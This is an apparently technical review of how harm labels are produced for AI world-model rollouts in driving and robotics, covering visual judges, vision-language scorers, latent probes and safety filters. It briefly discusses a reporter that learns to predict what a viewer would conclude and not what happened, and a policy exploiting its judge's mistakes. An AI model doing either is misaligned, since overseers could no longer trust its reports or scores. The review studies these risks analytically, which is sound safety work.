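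The researchers tested this on 300 difficult scenarios from NAVSIM, a benchmark built from real drives. In each scenario, one of two driving policies failed and the other succeeded. Used alone, the policies scored 47.7 and 47.2 on the benchmark's driving measure. Using Video2Reward to choose between them from ReSim's videos raised the score to 74.1. Always choosing the better policy would have scored 94.2, so Video2Reward and ReSim together achieved a little over half of the possible gain. Averaging the two policies' outputs, without a judge, already scored 66.8.

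Video2Reward is a promising way to compare plans, but its score isn't a harm label, because a low score can mean either that the car hit a child or that it drove too slowly on an empty road. A second test checked whether the judge ranked an expert's path above one drawn at random from another recording. The researchers assumed that the random path was worse and did not confirm this against actual harm.

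Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GroundedDream*, provide a cleaner measurement of a classifier's errors, though for task success. They trained a video classifier to recognise whether a robot arm had completed a task such as placing a bowl on a plate. It learned from 2,000 simulated attempts, and the researchers used another 500 to set the threshold for success. They then tested it on 500 new simulator videos whose outcomes the simulator knew:

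| Simulator's record | Classifier: success | Classifier: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 268 | 8 | 276 |
| Failure | 24 | 200 | 224 |

The classifier was right in 468 of 500 cases (93.6%). It mislabeled 24 of the 224 failures as successes, a false-positive rate of 10.7%, but only 8 of the 276 successes as failures (2.9%). Because false positives outnumbered false negatives, it estimated a success rate of 58.4% when the true rate was 55.2%.

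These error rates look small because successes and failures were about equally common, but serious harms are rare. Suppose a judge with the same error rates labels 1,000 driving rollouts, of which 20 contain a collision. It catches about 18 collisions, misses 2, and raises about 28 false alarms among the 980 safe rollouts, so roughly three in five of its collision labels are wrong. A developer could remove most of the false alarms by having people review all 46 or so alarms, but finding the two missed collisions would mean checking the other 954 videos.

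Liu and colleagues also checked the classifier's verdicts on generated videos. They took the robot's actions from 4,608 generated rollouts of one bowl task, replayed them in the physics simulator and compared the outcomes. They used macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and averages the result over successes and failures. On the 500 simulator videos in the table, macro-F1 works out at 93.5%. On videos from their best world model, it was between 70.0% and 86.2%, depending on how far the robot's policy had been trained. The comparison is loose, because the tasks and policies differ and because the lower figures combine the classifier's mistakes with the world model's. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that accuracy measured on a physics engine's videos will hold for generated ones.

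When no simulator can supply the answer, developers can train the classifier on human ratings of generated videos. Chu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *WorldPhy* to detect physically impossible events in robot videos. Four annotators with robotics experience watched about 2,000 generated videos and answered seven yes-or-no questions about each. One question was whether objects moved only because of valid contact. The answer is no if, for example, a cup rises while the gripper closes on empty space. The team used more than 12,000 of these ratings. It set some aside for testing and trained its judge, WorldPhyReward, on the rest.

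WorldPhyReward matched the annotators on 73.7% of 1,400 held-out ratings. Answering "no violation" every time would have matched them on 56.4%. Violations are often brief and occupy a small part of the image, and WorldPhyReward tended to miss them during training. Chu and colleagues therefore doubled the weight of violations in the loss, which raised accuracy from 66.8% to 73.7%. Accuracy was 69.5% on the question about contact, which matters most for harm.

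### Vision-language models

A vision-language model does not need to be trained to detect each particular harm. The developer gives it the video and a description of the harm, then asks whether the video shows it. This makes it the easiest automatic judge to adapt to new harms and new kinds of scene.

The SIMA Team used Google's Gemini models this way to let an agent practise without human help. One Gemini model proposed a task that seemed achievable in the agent's surroundings. The agent attempted it, and another Gemini model scored the video from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as a success. This second model was given only the task and the video, with no access to the game's internal variables. The team adjusted its scoring instructions until the scores matched human preferences on a small set of videos. The agent then trained on its own scored attempts.

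In ASKA, a Viking survival game it had never trained on, the agent at first succeeded on less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks and ended above the success threshold on all of them. The team then ran a version trained on Gemini's task proposals and directed it by hand through the game's technology tree. This version got much further than the original agent and built a shelter within an hour. That gives some independent support for the scores, because the game's rules determine whether a shelter stands.

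The team repeated the procedure in worlds generated by Genie 3. The agent practised in urban scenes, with tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and its scores rose on nearly all of them, often by 25 points or more. Its scores also rose on most tasks in natural scenes, where it had not practised. The evidence is weaker here because the same Gemini-based judge supplied both the training signal and the reported scores, and Genie 3 worlds have no rules engine against which to check those scores. A policy trained against a judge may also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Harm can also be harder to see than whether the agent has found a lollipop, because it can depend on a few centimetres or a single frame.

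*RoboJudge* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such models agree with people on generated videos of robots and human hands. For each of 800 videos, one annotator rated physical plausibility and task completion from 1 to 5, a second reviewed the ratings, and an expert settled the result. The physical plausibility ratings from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a correlation of 0.49 with the human ratings, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the human ratings. In one video, GPT-5.5 missed duplicated stickers and extra hands. Other judge models described a bottle as landing on its target when it stood beside it, and a robot as opening a refrigerator whose door stayed shut.

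Newer models do better. On the held-out ratings that Chu and colleagues collected, GPT-6 Astra agreed with the annotators 66.8% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 71.1%, close to the specially trained WorldPhyReward. On contact, Gemini 3.8 Flash matched WorldPhyReward at 69.7%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 59.8%. A model that misjudges whether a gripper touched a cup could make the same kind of mistake about whether a car's bumper touched a pedestrian.

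Fine-tuning helps, but the gains don't fully carry over to other data. Ma and colleagues trained a small model, RoboJudge-9B, on 12,000 videos, and it reached a correlation of 0.65 on physical plausibility in their own benchmark. When Chu and colleagues ran the same model on their own videos, its correlation with their annotators' ratings was 0.43. The two teams also used different rating scales, which may explain some of the drop. Anyone who applies an existing judge to a new world model should collect fresh human ratings first.

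### What frames cannot show

Even a judge that reads every image correctly would miss some harms, most clearly those that depend on force. A gripper resting on a person's hand and one pressing hard enough to injure it can produce nearly identical frames. Without the impulse that CARLA logs, the judge has to estimate severity from the speed before contact and the movement afterwards. This works tolerably for a car hitting a pedestrian but badly for a gripper slowly squeezing a hand.

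Heat leaves even less visible evidence. Kim and colleagues needed a thermal camera to label the overheated wax, and a person watching only the colour video could not have labelled it.

Contact can also happen out of sight, as when the rear of a turning car clips a cyclist. Liu and colleagues point out that a gripper's fingers may cover the point of contact as they close. When their annotators checked generated videos for successful grasps, they could answer "unknown" if something blocked the view or the video ended too early.

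Other injuries, such as a strained back or a concussion, may show no sign until hours later, and the videos in the Veo (Robotics) study lasted eight seconds. In the same study, any crack the scissors made in the laptop's screen was also hidden, because the lid was closed. The human viewers had to infer the damage from what they knew about scissors and screens.

In driving, most harms worth labelling are visible. Collisions with pedestrians and other vehicles are large enough to see easily, additional cameras can cover the sides and rear of the car, and the speed of an impact is a reasonable guide to its severity. Later frames can also show what earlier ones hid. If a gripper's fingers cover the handle of a cup, the viewer can wait to see whether the cup rises with the gripper. A good visual judge may be enough for a project concerned with frontal collisions.

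The argument is weaker for the remaining harms because they aren't a random sample. Suppose 100 rollouts end in harm, 90 in view of the cameras and 10 out of view at the rear of the car. A perfect viewer labels the 90 correctly and writes "no harm" for the other 10. A reporter could average out random errors over more data, but each additional label of a rear collision teaches it the same wrong answer. Overall accuracy would still look high, especially if the same viewer also labelled the test set.

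Waiting for later evidence is also less reliable in a neural world model, because the model may not preserve objects that leave the frame. When a camera next points behind the car, the video may show an unhurt cyclist or an empty road, even if the car hit the cyclist.

### When the reporter learns to predict the viewer

Because of these blind spots, a reporter trained on a viewer's verdicts may learn to predict what the viewer would conclude instead of reporting what happened. Christiano and colleagues described this problem, and called the first kind of reporter a human simulator and the second a direct translator.

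Suppose a visual judge mislabels 300 of 10,000 rollouts. A reporter that predicts the judge's verdict matches every label, so it has a lower loss than a reporter that always gives the depicted outcome, which disagrees with 300 labels. More rollouts labeled by the same judge only increase this advantage. If the judge happens to make no mistakes on the training data, the two reporters have equal loss, and which one the network learns depends on which is easier to learn.

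In CARLA, labels are computed from the stored state, L = h(s), so they include collisions off camera and penalise a reporter that imitates the viewer. Without a stored state, labels are judged from the video instead, L = J(v). These labels never differ from the viewer's judgment, so a reporter that imitates the viewer is no longer penalised.

One existing model, WorldPhyReward, is trained to predict a viewer's verdict. Its 73.7% accuracy is how often it agrees with the annotators. If all four annotators tended to overlook a certain kind of gap between gripper and cup, a version of the model that ignored such gaps would score higher than one that detected them. Chu and colleagues set out to match human ratings, so this is not a flaw in their work, but a developer who used those ratings as harm labels would be training a human simulator by design.

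Video2Reward is in a better position, at least within CARLA, because its training scores came from the simulator's state. Those scores include collisions that no frame showed, so Video2Reward could learn that certain turns close to a cyclist tend to end in a collision. But when it labels ReSim's videos, a reporter trained on those labels learns to predict the network's judgments instead of a person's, including any mistakes the network makes on realistic streets.

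The loss of information is most serious when the reporter reads the world model's latents. A latent may still encode the cyclist beside the rear wheel after the cyclist has left the picture. A reporter that used this information to predict a collision would be penalized for contradicting the viewer's label, so training would push it to ignore the only information that might still reveal the collision.

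Developers can reduce labeling errors by generating more camera views. They can also let the judge answer "unknown", as Liu and colleagues' annotators did, and leave those rollouts out of the training data. Leaving them out avoids teaching the reporter a false "no harm", but it also means the reporter gets no training on the cases that are hard to see.

Developers can also use a simulator that logs collisions to measure which harms the judge misses. They could render crashes in CARLA, including rear collisions and collisions hidden by obstacles, show the judge only the video, and compare its verdicts with the collision log. This would give a miss rate for each kind of harm, whereas most published tests give a single average. These rates would apply only to CARLA's images and the kinds of harm the developers thought to include.

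## Decoding physical state from the world model's latents

The latent behind a generated frame may contain information that a visual judge cannot see, such as the position of a cyclist who has left the picture. A state decoder is a formula or small network that converts a latent into physical quantities such as positions and speeds. With a good decoder, a developer could apply the same harm rule *h* used in CARLA to these quantities, without anyone having to watch the video.

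### From latent to label

The method has four steps:

1. The developer collects scenes that come with both camera frames, *o*, and a record of the true state, *s*.
2. The world model's encoder turns the frames into latents, z = E(o).
3. The developer fits a decoder *g* so that g(z) comes as close as possible to *s*, usually by minimising the average squared error, ‖g(z) − s‖².
4. The world model predicts the consequences of a plan, which gives imagined latents ẑ. The decoder estimates the state from each of them, and the harm rule computes the label:

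L = h(g(ẑ))

At the zebra crossing, *g* would output the positions of the car and the pedestrian in metres, and *h* would check whether their bodies overlap. Only the first three steps need privileged state. After that, the developer can label as many rollouts as the world model can produce.

Researchers usually score decoders of continuous quantities with R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the decoder's mean squared error to the quantity's variance. A perfect decoder scores 1, a decoder that always guesses the average scores 0, and a decoder that does worse than that gets a negative score.

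The simplest decoder is a probe. The developer freezes the world model and fits *g* to its latents, often as a linear formula. This takes little compute and works with any model whose internals are accessible, but a probe cannot recover information that the encoder has discarded.

A developer can train the decoding head jointly with the world model by adding the decoding error to the world model's training loss. This adjusts the encoder as well as the decoder, and so trains the encoder to keep the state. Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026) did this in *PhyLatent* with a joint-embedding model, using the positions and poses of robots and objects from a simulator, and removed the head after training. The drawback is that the world model's training data must include the state, which ordinary driving video lacks.

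A developer can also skip decoding the state and train a classifier to predict harm directly from the latent. This suits harms that are hard to write as a formula, such as spilling the contents of a bag. It also handles uncertainty better. Suppose that, given the latent, a pedestrian is equally likely to stay on the kerb or step 2 metres into the lane. A decoder that minimises squared error will output 1 metre, which matches neither outcome, and *h* will then return a single label for that position. A classifier can output a 0.5 probability of harm. But with a classifier, the developer has no distance to inspect when a label looks wrong, and has to retrain it if the definition of harm changes.

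All three need paired data, and most of it comes from physics simulators. For *RIGIDBENCH*, Jain and Wu (2026) rendered 5,000 training clips of falling, rolling and colliding objects and stored each object's position, orientation, velocity and contacts for every frame. Real scenes need instruments, such as the thermal camera that Kim and colleagues pointed at the wax, or the wrist force sensors on the robots in RH20T, a public collection of robot recordings. Each instrument measures only a few quantities. A simulator is the only practical source of paired data for a car striking a pedestrian, so the decoder has to learn from rendered streets and then work on realistic ones.

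### What probes recover from video models

Jain and Wu probed Wan 2.2, an open-weight video diffusion model. They encoded their simulator clips, added noise as in diffusion training, and recorded the network's internal activations after each of its 30 processing blocks. For each object they averaged the activations over the image patches it covered, which gave 3,072 numbers, and fitted probes from these numbers to the simulator's record. The table shows average scores over all blocks and noise levels:

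| Quantity | Linear probe | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Position (R²) | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Orientation (R²) | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Velocity (R²) | −15.0 | −0.01 |
| Angular velocity (R²) | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Contact normal (R²) | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Contact, yes or no (AUC) | 0.80 | 0.82 |

The contact normal is the direction in which two touching surfaces push on each other. AUC is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random moment with contact than to a random moment without it, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

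These results would support a rough overlap rule, which needs positions, but not a threshold on impact speed. The contact score also counts an object touching fixed geometry such as a ramp, so it is less useful than it looks. Some of the signal doesn't come from Wan's training. A linear probe on a network of the same design with random weights reached 0.39 for position and 0.70 for contact, because the compressed video and the arrangement of patches already carry spatial information.

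A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses. To test whether Wan uses position information, Jain and Wu fitted a linear formula for position, deleted the directions it relied on from the activations, and repeated this until almost no position information remained. This took between 23 and 50 of the 3,072 directions. Deleting them raised Wan's denoising loss by 0.60 on average, compared with 0.01 for the same number of random directions and 0.02 for other directions that carried as much variation. Wan's denoising therefore depends on the directions the probe uses to predict position.

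A model that uses position internally may still generate objects that move incorrectly. Jain and Wu gave eight video models the first frame and a short description of 100 simulated scenes and compared the generated motion with the simulator's. Wan's videos had the highest structural similarity (SSIM, a standard measure of how alike two images look), at 0.93, but their objects were off by 2.6 times the distance they should have travelled. Seedance 2.0 Fast had the lowest SSIM, 0.72, and the smallest motion error, 2.0 times the distance. Across the eight models, higher SSIM went with larger motion errors (correlation 0.89).

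Some of this error comes from motion that differs from the simulator's but is also possible, because the first frame doesn't show how bouncy a ball is. Eight models, some variants of each other, are also too few to establish a general rule. Still, a developer who picks a world model for harm labels by how realistic its video looks could easily pick one of the worst at motion. The largest errors came in the simplest task, a single falling object, where an early mistake affects every later position. Further training on the 5,000 simulator clips cut Wan's motion error by about a fifth and left its SSIM almost unchanged.

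Velocity can be decoded in simpler settings. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) probed three video diffusion models using simulated clips of rolling balls, colliding balls and projectiles. Linear probes recovered speed, direction, total momentum and even the strength of gravity, which can't be determined from a single frame. The two studies probably disagree because Jain and Wu's task was harder. Kneifl and colleagues used a few objects in uncluttered scenes and fitted separate probes for each scenario, while Jain and Wu's probes had to recover full 3D velocity at each moment, across five tasks in furnished rooms.

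How well the probes work on changed scenes matters more to a labeller. Kneifl and colleagues tested their probes on scenes with a different floor, object shape, camera angle or number of balls. They kept each probe's direction fixed and used ten labelled videos of the new scene to correct its scale and offset. With this correction, the median R² fell only from 0.98 to 0.88 for Wan 2.1 and from 0.98 to 0.91 for CogVideoX-1.5, but from 0.84 to 0.30 for Open-Sora 2.0. Changes of camera angle caused the largest drops.

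A harm rule stated in metres depends on that correction. A decoder with the right direction but the wrong scale would rank pedestrians correctly from nearest to farthest but get all their distances wrong. A developer who fits a decoder in CARLA and applies it to realistic streets would therefore need some real scenes with measured positions.

The timing of a decoded event is also coarser than in CARLA. Wan's compression merges four frames into one latent frame. At 24 frames per second, each latent frame covers a sixth of a second, in which a car at 8 metres per second travels 1.3 metres. These networks also process the whole clip at once, so the latent frames for one moment contain information about others. In Wan 2.1, Kneifl and colleagues predicted a ball's speed after a collision from latent frames before it, and their score was 80% of what they got using frames after it.

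Neither study tests whether a decoder can find people the camera cannot see, which would be its most attractive use. Both teams decoded each object from the patches at its location, which the simulator supplied. Kneifl and colleagues got better results from the 1–2% of patches around an object than from the whole frame. In an imagined rollout, no simulator supplies the location, so a tracker would have to find the object first. A tracker cannot follow a pedestrian who is still behind a van, and Jain and Wu excluded every moment when an object covered no patch. It is still unknown whether video models keep decodable information about a cyclist who has left the frame.

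### When a readable quantity does not shape the forecast

Correctly decoding a runaway trolley's mass as 200 kilograms helps a labeller only if the world model's forecast also makes the trolley behave like a heavy one. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested decoding and forecasting separately. In their simulated world, PokeWorld, a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, stiffness and the drag that slows them as they glide. The researchers trained small joint-embedding world models on this data and fitted linear probes to the models' latents.

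To measure whether a forecast used a quantity, they compared how strongly it affected the forecast with how strongly it affected the simulator's true outcome. A ratio of 1 means that the forecast responds as the physics does, and 0 means that it ignores the quantity. The ratios below are for the predicted effect of a push:

| Model | R² for mass | Response to mass | Error of predicted push |
|---|---|---|---|
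| Baseline | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| With extra training targets that depend on mass | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| With the true mass as an input | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

The extra targets made mass much easier to read from the latents, but the predicted pushes became no more accurate. A probe could also read drag almost perfectly from that model's latents while objects glided, yet the model predicted that objects with more drag would glide further. A simpler model's latents revealed less about drag, but its predicted glides became shorter with increasing drag at almost exactly the right rate. Probe scores therefore don't show whether a model's imagined collisions are right.

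The same experiments show that a missing quantity can be added to the latent by training the world model to predict a signal that depends on it. When the model received touch readings as input but only had to predict images, a probe could not recover stiffness (R² of −0.01). When it received only images but had to predict touch, R² was 0.43, and with touch as both input and target it was 0.50. Stiffness hardly changes how an object moves, so encoding it does little to improve image prediction. It strongly affects the peak force on the finger, so encoding it helps the model predict touch.

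Tan and colleagues found the same pattern in real robot recordings from RH20T. A probe read the current force with an R² of 0.88 when the world model took force as an input and was also trained to predict it, but the score fell to −0.16 when force was only an input. An untrained network that passed the readings through scored 0.91, so training the model to predict only images had made the force unreadable to the probe. A world model used to label a gripper squeezing a hand should therefore be trained to predict force from the start. The models in these experiments were small and used a two-dimensional world or low-resolution video, and larger ones may retain more of this information without being trained to predict it.

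Velocity is also easier to decode from models that have to predict further ahead. Models that predicted only the next step gave velocity scores between 0.11 and 0.40, depending on the set-up. Adding predictions 4 and 16 steps ahead raised the scores to between 0.35 and 0.78. A ball's speed barely changes the next frame but has a large effect on where the ball is 16 frames later.

### Classifying failure directly

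Latent safety filters use the third kind of decoder, a classifier that goes straight from latent to harm. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, the researchers trained a network ℓ to give positive values for safe latents and negative values for failures. Its loss is

mean over safe frames of max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) + mean over failure frames of max(0, δ + ℓ(z))

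where δ is a positive margin. With δ = 1, a safe frame with ℓ = 1.5 adds nothing to the loss, one with ℓ = 0.2 adds 0.8, and one with ℓ = −0.5 adds 1.5. The margin stops the network from settling on zero everywhere. Taking a separate mean for each class lets 50 failures count as much as 5,000 safe frames, which helps when harm is rare. It also means that ℓ is a score and not a probability of harm.

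The failure set consists of all latents that the classifier marks as failures:

F = {z : ℓ(z) < 0}

A latent can lie outside F even though harm has become unavoidable. The filter therefore also learns a value V, using the world model to predict the next latent z′ after each possible action:

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′)}

V is negative if the latent is already a failure or if even the best action leads to one. For stochastic world models, the formula uses the average V(z′) for each action. In one simulated task, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In a failed episode, the classifier marked only the last frame as a failure, at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen, but V turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

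In that task the labels came from the simulator, which stored the angle of each red block. For a real robot handling an open bag of sweets, the team labelled spills by hand in 1,300 recordings. The method worked very well in a simple test where a car had to steer around a fixed obstacle. The latent filter misjudged whether the car could still avoid a collision in 2.4% of states, compared with 1.9% for a filter that received the car's true position. But in that test the whole situation was visible, and the classifier had to learn only one kind of failure.

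Kim and colleagues distinguished two cases in which the observations leave something out. In an "estimation gap", the latent does not reveal whether harm is happening now, as with the overheated wax in colour images. In a "prediction gap", the harm is obvious once it happens, but the latent lacks the information needed to predict it. Their example was an opaque bottle that might be empty or full of rice. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the model that used only colour images put the risk of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper did this only once. The van at the zebra crossing also creates a prediction gap.

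They also proposed a check for estimation gaps that a developer can run before building a filter. It estimates what share of the uncertainty about the harm label an observation removes. For the wax, colour images removed 22% and thermal images 80%. Their plain accuracies were much closer, at 87% and 97%, because most frames were safe and a classifier could score well by labelling every frame safe.

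Even when the information is in the images, the encoder may discard it, as it did with the block in the maze. Mootz and colleagues devised a measure of how much this costs. They divide all combinations of latent and action into cells of similar cases and count the logged moves in each. The "overlap" is the share of safe moves that lie in a cell with at least one hazard:

overlap = (safe moves in cells that contain a hazard) / (all safe moves)

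Suppose one cell holds 60 safe moves, and another holds 40 safe moves and one hazard. A filter that gives one verdict per cell and accepts no hazards must refuse the second cell. This refuses 40 of the 100 safe moves, so the overlap is 0.40. Applying the same argument to every cell proves that no filter of this type can refuse fewer safe moves without accepting a logged hazard.

In the maze, the overlap was about 0.97 for the latent of the planner trained without labels and about 0.45 for the separate encoder trained only on labels. Adding the labels to the planner's own training barely helped, with an overlap of about 0.95, so training a head jointly does not guarantee that the encoder will keep information about the obstacle. The values depend on cell size, and with twice as many cells, the separate encoder's overlap fell to 0.37. The measure is therefore useful for comparing latents at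 the same resolution, but not as an absolute error rate. A trained classifier can also distinguish cases within a cell, which is why the actual filters refused far fewer safe moves than these overlaps suggest.

All three filters accepted about 2% of hazards overall, but the filter on the planner's latent accepted 15% of the hazards that the block caused, compared with 3% for the filter on the separate encoder. The planner-latent filter still met its overall target because most hazards involved the walls, and the ball's position and speed were enough for it to avoid those.

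### Which collisions a 25-millimetre error can label

*Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (An, Jia and colleagues, 2026) fitted linear probes to the latents of small world models for two simulated robot tasks. The probes located the object with an error of 25 to 30 mm in Square, a one-armed task, and 84 mm in Transport, a two-armed task. Features from a general-purpose image network gave similar errors of 30 mm and 88 mm, so training on the task had not made the decoded positions much more precise.

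Suppose a decoder estimates the gap between a gripper and a person's hand, with errors that follow a bell curve around zero and have a standard deviation of 25 mm. The developer labels a frame as contact if the decoded gap is zero or less:

| True gap | Chance that the label says "contact" |
|---|---|
| 0 mm (touching) | 50% |
| 10 mm | 34% |
| 25 mm | 16% |
| 50 mm | 2% |
| 75 mm | 0.1% |

The first row is the most damaging because solid objects touch without sinking into each other, so the true gap at contact is about zero and the rule fails to detect half of all contacts. The developer can catch 95% of contacts by raising the threshold to 41 mm, but the false-alarm rate then drops to 5% only when the true gap is at least 82 mm. This decoder therefore can't reliably distinguish a touch from a 2 cm gap.

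If the decoder estimates the gripper and the hand separately, each with an error of 25 mm, the combined error is 35 mm and the 82 mm increases to 116 mm. A single error of 84 mm, as in Transport, would increase it to 28 cm.

Labelling whole rollouts makes false alarms more common, because a rollout counts as harmful if any frame does. Under the original rule, a gripper that stays 50 mm from the hand has a 2% chance of producing a false contact in each frame. Over 20 frames, the chance of at least one false contact would be 37% if the errors in different frames were independent. In practice, neighbouring frames have similar errors, so the true figure lies between 2% and 37%. Averaging the decoded gap over several frames would reduce independent errors, but it could also smooth away a brief touch.

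Decoded speeds are less reliable than decoded positions. A developer can estimate speed by comparing two decoded positions, but if these are a sixth of a second apart and each is off by 25 mm, the speed is off by about 0.21 metres per second. That is twice the household-object simulator's damage threshold of 0.1 metres per second, so a developer could not use this decoder to apply the threshold.

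These figures are all for tabletop scenes. If errors grew in proportion to the scene, a decoder that is off by 25 mm across a one-metre table would be off by half a metre across 20 metres of road. It could then distinguish a collision from a miss only if the miss was by about 1.6 metres or more, and cars often pass cyclists more closely than that. The calculation also assumes that the errors average out to zero, but a new camera angle can shift every decoded position in the same direction.

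### Tested on real frames, used on imagined ones

Most of the scores above come from latents of true frames. Jain and Wu, like Kneifl and colleagues, fed the networks noised simulator videos and never probed a model while it was generating its own video. A labeller needs the decoder to work on imagined latents, which can drift away from anything the decoder saw in training. The decoder may then misread them even if it passed every test on true frames. In the simpler car test that accompanied the sweets experiment, imagined rollouts were limited to 25 steps to keep them close to the training data.

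A developer can test for this by replaying recorded episodes. The world model receives the opening frames and the robot's recorded actions, then predicts the latents that follow. The decoder estimates the state from each latent, and the developer compares the estimate with the recorded state at each step. Rollouts are worth labelling only up to the step at which the error becomes too large for the harm rule. This test does not distinguish decoder errors from prediction errors, since even a perfect decoder will report the wrong state if the world model predicts the wrong future. With a video model, but not a latent-only one, people can also check the decoded positions against the generated frames.

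The few tests on imagined latents are encouraging over short horizons. An and colleagues decoded predictions one short burst of actions ahead. In Square, the decoded object position was off by 21.9 mm, no worse than the 25.3 mm they measured on latents of real frames. They also restarted the simulator from 200 saved states and tried eight different actions from each. The decoded effect of an action on the gripper's position correlated with the true effect at 0.81 in Square and 0.84 in Transport. This matters because harm labels are meant to compare plans.

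Over longer horizons, the result depended on what the latent contained. Kim and colleagues rolled their wax models forward for 16 steps and classified the predicted latents. The colour-only model raised a false alarm in 15% of all cases, and the model with thermal images did so in 0.4%. In one episode, the colour-only model predicted that the wax would overheat while the robot was lifting the pan off the hotplate.

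Zeng and colleagues found a failure that a test on real frames would have missed. A robot had two candidate plans for moving a cube. In the simulator, the first failed and the second succeeded. When the researchers ran both plans and encoded the real outcomes, the latents correctly placed the second plan closer to the goal. The world model's predicted latents reversed the order, so the planner chose the plan that failed.

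Their training method addresses this problem by applying the same state head *H* to both kinds of latent:

loss = ‖H(z) − s‖² + ‖H(ẑ) − s⁺‖²

Here s⁺ is the true state at the moment that ẑ predicts. Adding this term and four others to training reduced the share of comparisons in which the cube model failed to distinguish the outcomes of different actions from 14.5% to 7.7%. Adding only the state head raised average planning success over four tasks from 79.9% to 81.8%, compared with 86.5% for the full method, so the head alone accounts for a small part of the gain.

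The second term has a side effect on harm labels. If the imagined latent depicts a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, but the pedestrian stepped out in the recording, training teaches the head to report the recorded position. This may correct some of the world model's mistakes, but the label no longer describes the rollout in which the driving software acted.

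## How labels inherit the world model's errors

Even if a visual judge or state decoder made no mistakes, so that every label L matched the depicted outcome D, some labels would still inherit the world model's errors, because D can differ from the real outcome Y.

### Wrong depictions and misreadings

If a rollout depicts the real outcome (D = Y) and the label describes the rollout correctly (L = D), the label is right about reality (L = Y). A wrong label therefore requires a wrong depiction (D ≠ Y), a misreading (L ≠ D), or both. The probability that at least one of two errors occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

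P(L ≠ Y) ≤ P(D ≠ Y) + P(L ≠ D)

The sum is only an upper limit because two errors in the same rollout cancel. For example, the real car would hit the pedestrian, the video shows a near miss, and the judge mistakes the near miss for a collision. The label is then right by accident. Allowing for these cases gives the exact figure:

P(L ≠ Y) = P(D ≠ Y) + P(L ≠ D) − 2 · P(both errors)

If a world model depicts the wrong outcome in 8% of rollouts and a judge misreads 3%, between 5% and 11% of the labels are wrong, depending on how often the errors coincide. Replacing the judge with a perfect decoder reduces P(L ≠ D) to zero but leaves P(D ≠ Y) unchanged, so exactly 8% of the labels are wrong, all of them inherited errors. If the judge's mistakes had all cancelled the world model's, this replacement would raise the share of wrong labels from 5% to 8%.

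Some disagreement between D and Y is harmless, because the future is partly a matter of chance. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind the van and into the car's path in 12% of real approaches, and the world model depicts a collision in 12% of its rollouts. One rollout and one real drive will then disagree 2 × 0.12 × 0.88 = 21% of the time, although nobody could build a better model from the same opening frames. A harm reporter averages over many labels, so what hurts it is a gap between the two rates:

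|P(D = 1 | o, a) − P(Y = 1 | o, a)|

### Why a decoder agrees with a wrong video

A state decoder and a video decoder both start from the predicted latent ẑ. If the dynamics network wrongly moves the pedestrian back to the kerb, ẑ encodes that error, and both the video frames and the decoded coordinates place the pedestrian on the kerb. The world model computed ẑ from the opening frames, the action and random noise, so once *o* and *a* are known, the label adds no information about the real outcome. The opening latent may contain relevant information that the forecast doesn't use, like the drag that Tan and colleagues could decode from a model that predicted the wrong glide. But a developer would need to train on real outcomes to turn that information into a harm label.

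Agreement between the decoder and the video is therefore weak evidence that the forecast is right. Suppose 5% of all forecasts are wrong, and the decoder and the video agree in 97% of rollouts with a correct forecast and 96% of rollouts with a wrong one. Among the rollouts where they agree, 4.95% of forecasts are wrong, almost the same as the overall rate. Disagreement is more informative, because at least one of the two must have misread the latent.

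In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested Cosmos Policy, a robot model of this kind that predicts future images and also outputs a value for how well the task will go. They took successful demonstrations from LIBERO, a simulated set of household tasks, and altered the actions, for example by loosening the grip or releasing an object early. They then ran every altered sequence in the simulator to check whether it failed. On one group of tasks, Cosmos Policy gave a value above 0.5 to 79% of the 484 failures and about 70% of the successes. Its values distinguished failures from successes no better than guessing.

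That experiment does not show whether the forecast was wrong or the value output scored it incorrectly. A smaller test on a real robot arm comes closer to separating these two errors. Xu and colleagues gave another world model, Ctrl-World, 15 action sequences that had failed to pick up and place a cup. An automatic measure, which compared the predicted latents with recordings of success and failure, classified 13 of the predictions as successes. Three people who did not know which model had made the videos judged 8 to be successes by majority vote. If the people judged the videos correctly, the world model showed the wrong outcome in 8 of them, and the automatic measure misclassified at least 5.

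### Why recordings teach safe endings

In *SAFER*, Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain that a driving world model is reliable only for the states and actions in its training data, and that recordings of competent driving rarely contain failures. To correct the model's predictions about bad driving, a developer needs examples of bad driving, which nobody can collect on public roads.

Even when a recording contains a dangerous situation, it usually shows only what one driver did about it. Xu and colleagues prove a simple result about such data. Suppose every situation x appears with a single action, a = π(x). For any predictor f(x, a), there is a second predictor

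h(x) = f(x, π(x))

that ignores the action and fits the data equally well. If every recorded driver brakes for pedestrians, a model can learn that pedestrians come to no harm without learning that the braking protected them. Training does not force a network to this solution, since it may generalise from similar situations in which drivers acted differently. But the recordings alone do not rule it out.

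The result is survivorship bias, a tendency to predict safe endings because nearly all the recordings ended safely. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) measured it with 100 real dashcam videos, each ending in a collision involving the car that carried the camera. The researchers started each prediction about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 or 0.5 seconds before impact. They gave the world model one image and the path the car took, but no information about how anyone else would move. People then watched the generated videos in random order, without knowing which model had made them, and recorded whether a collision occurred.

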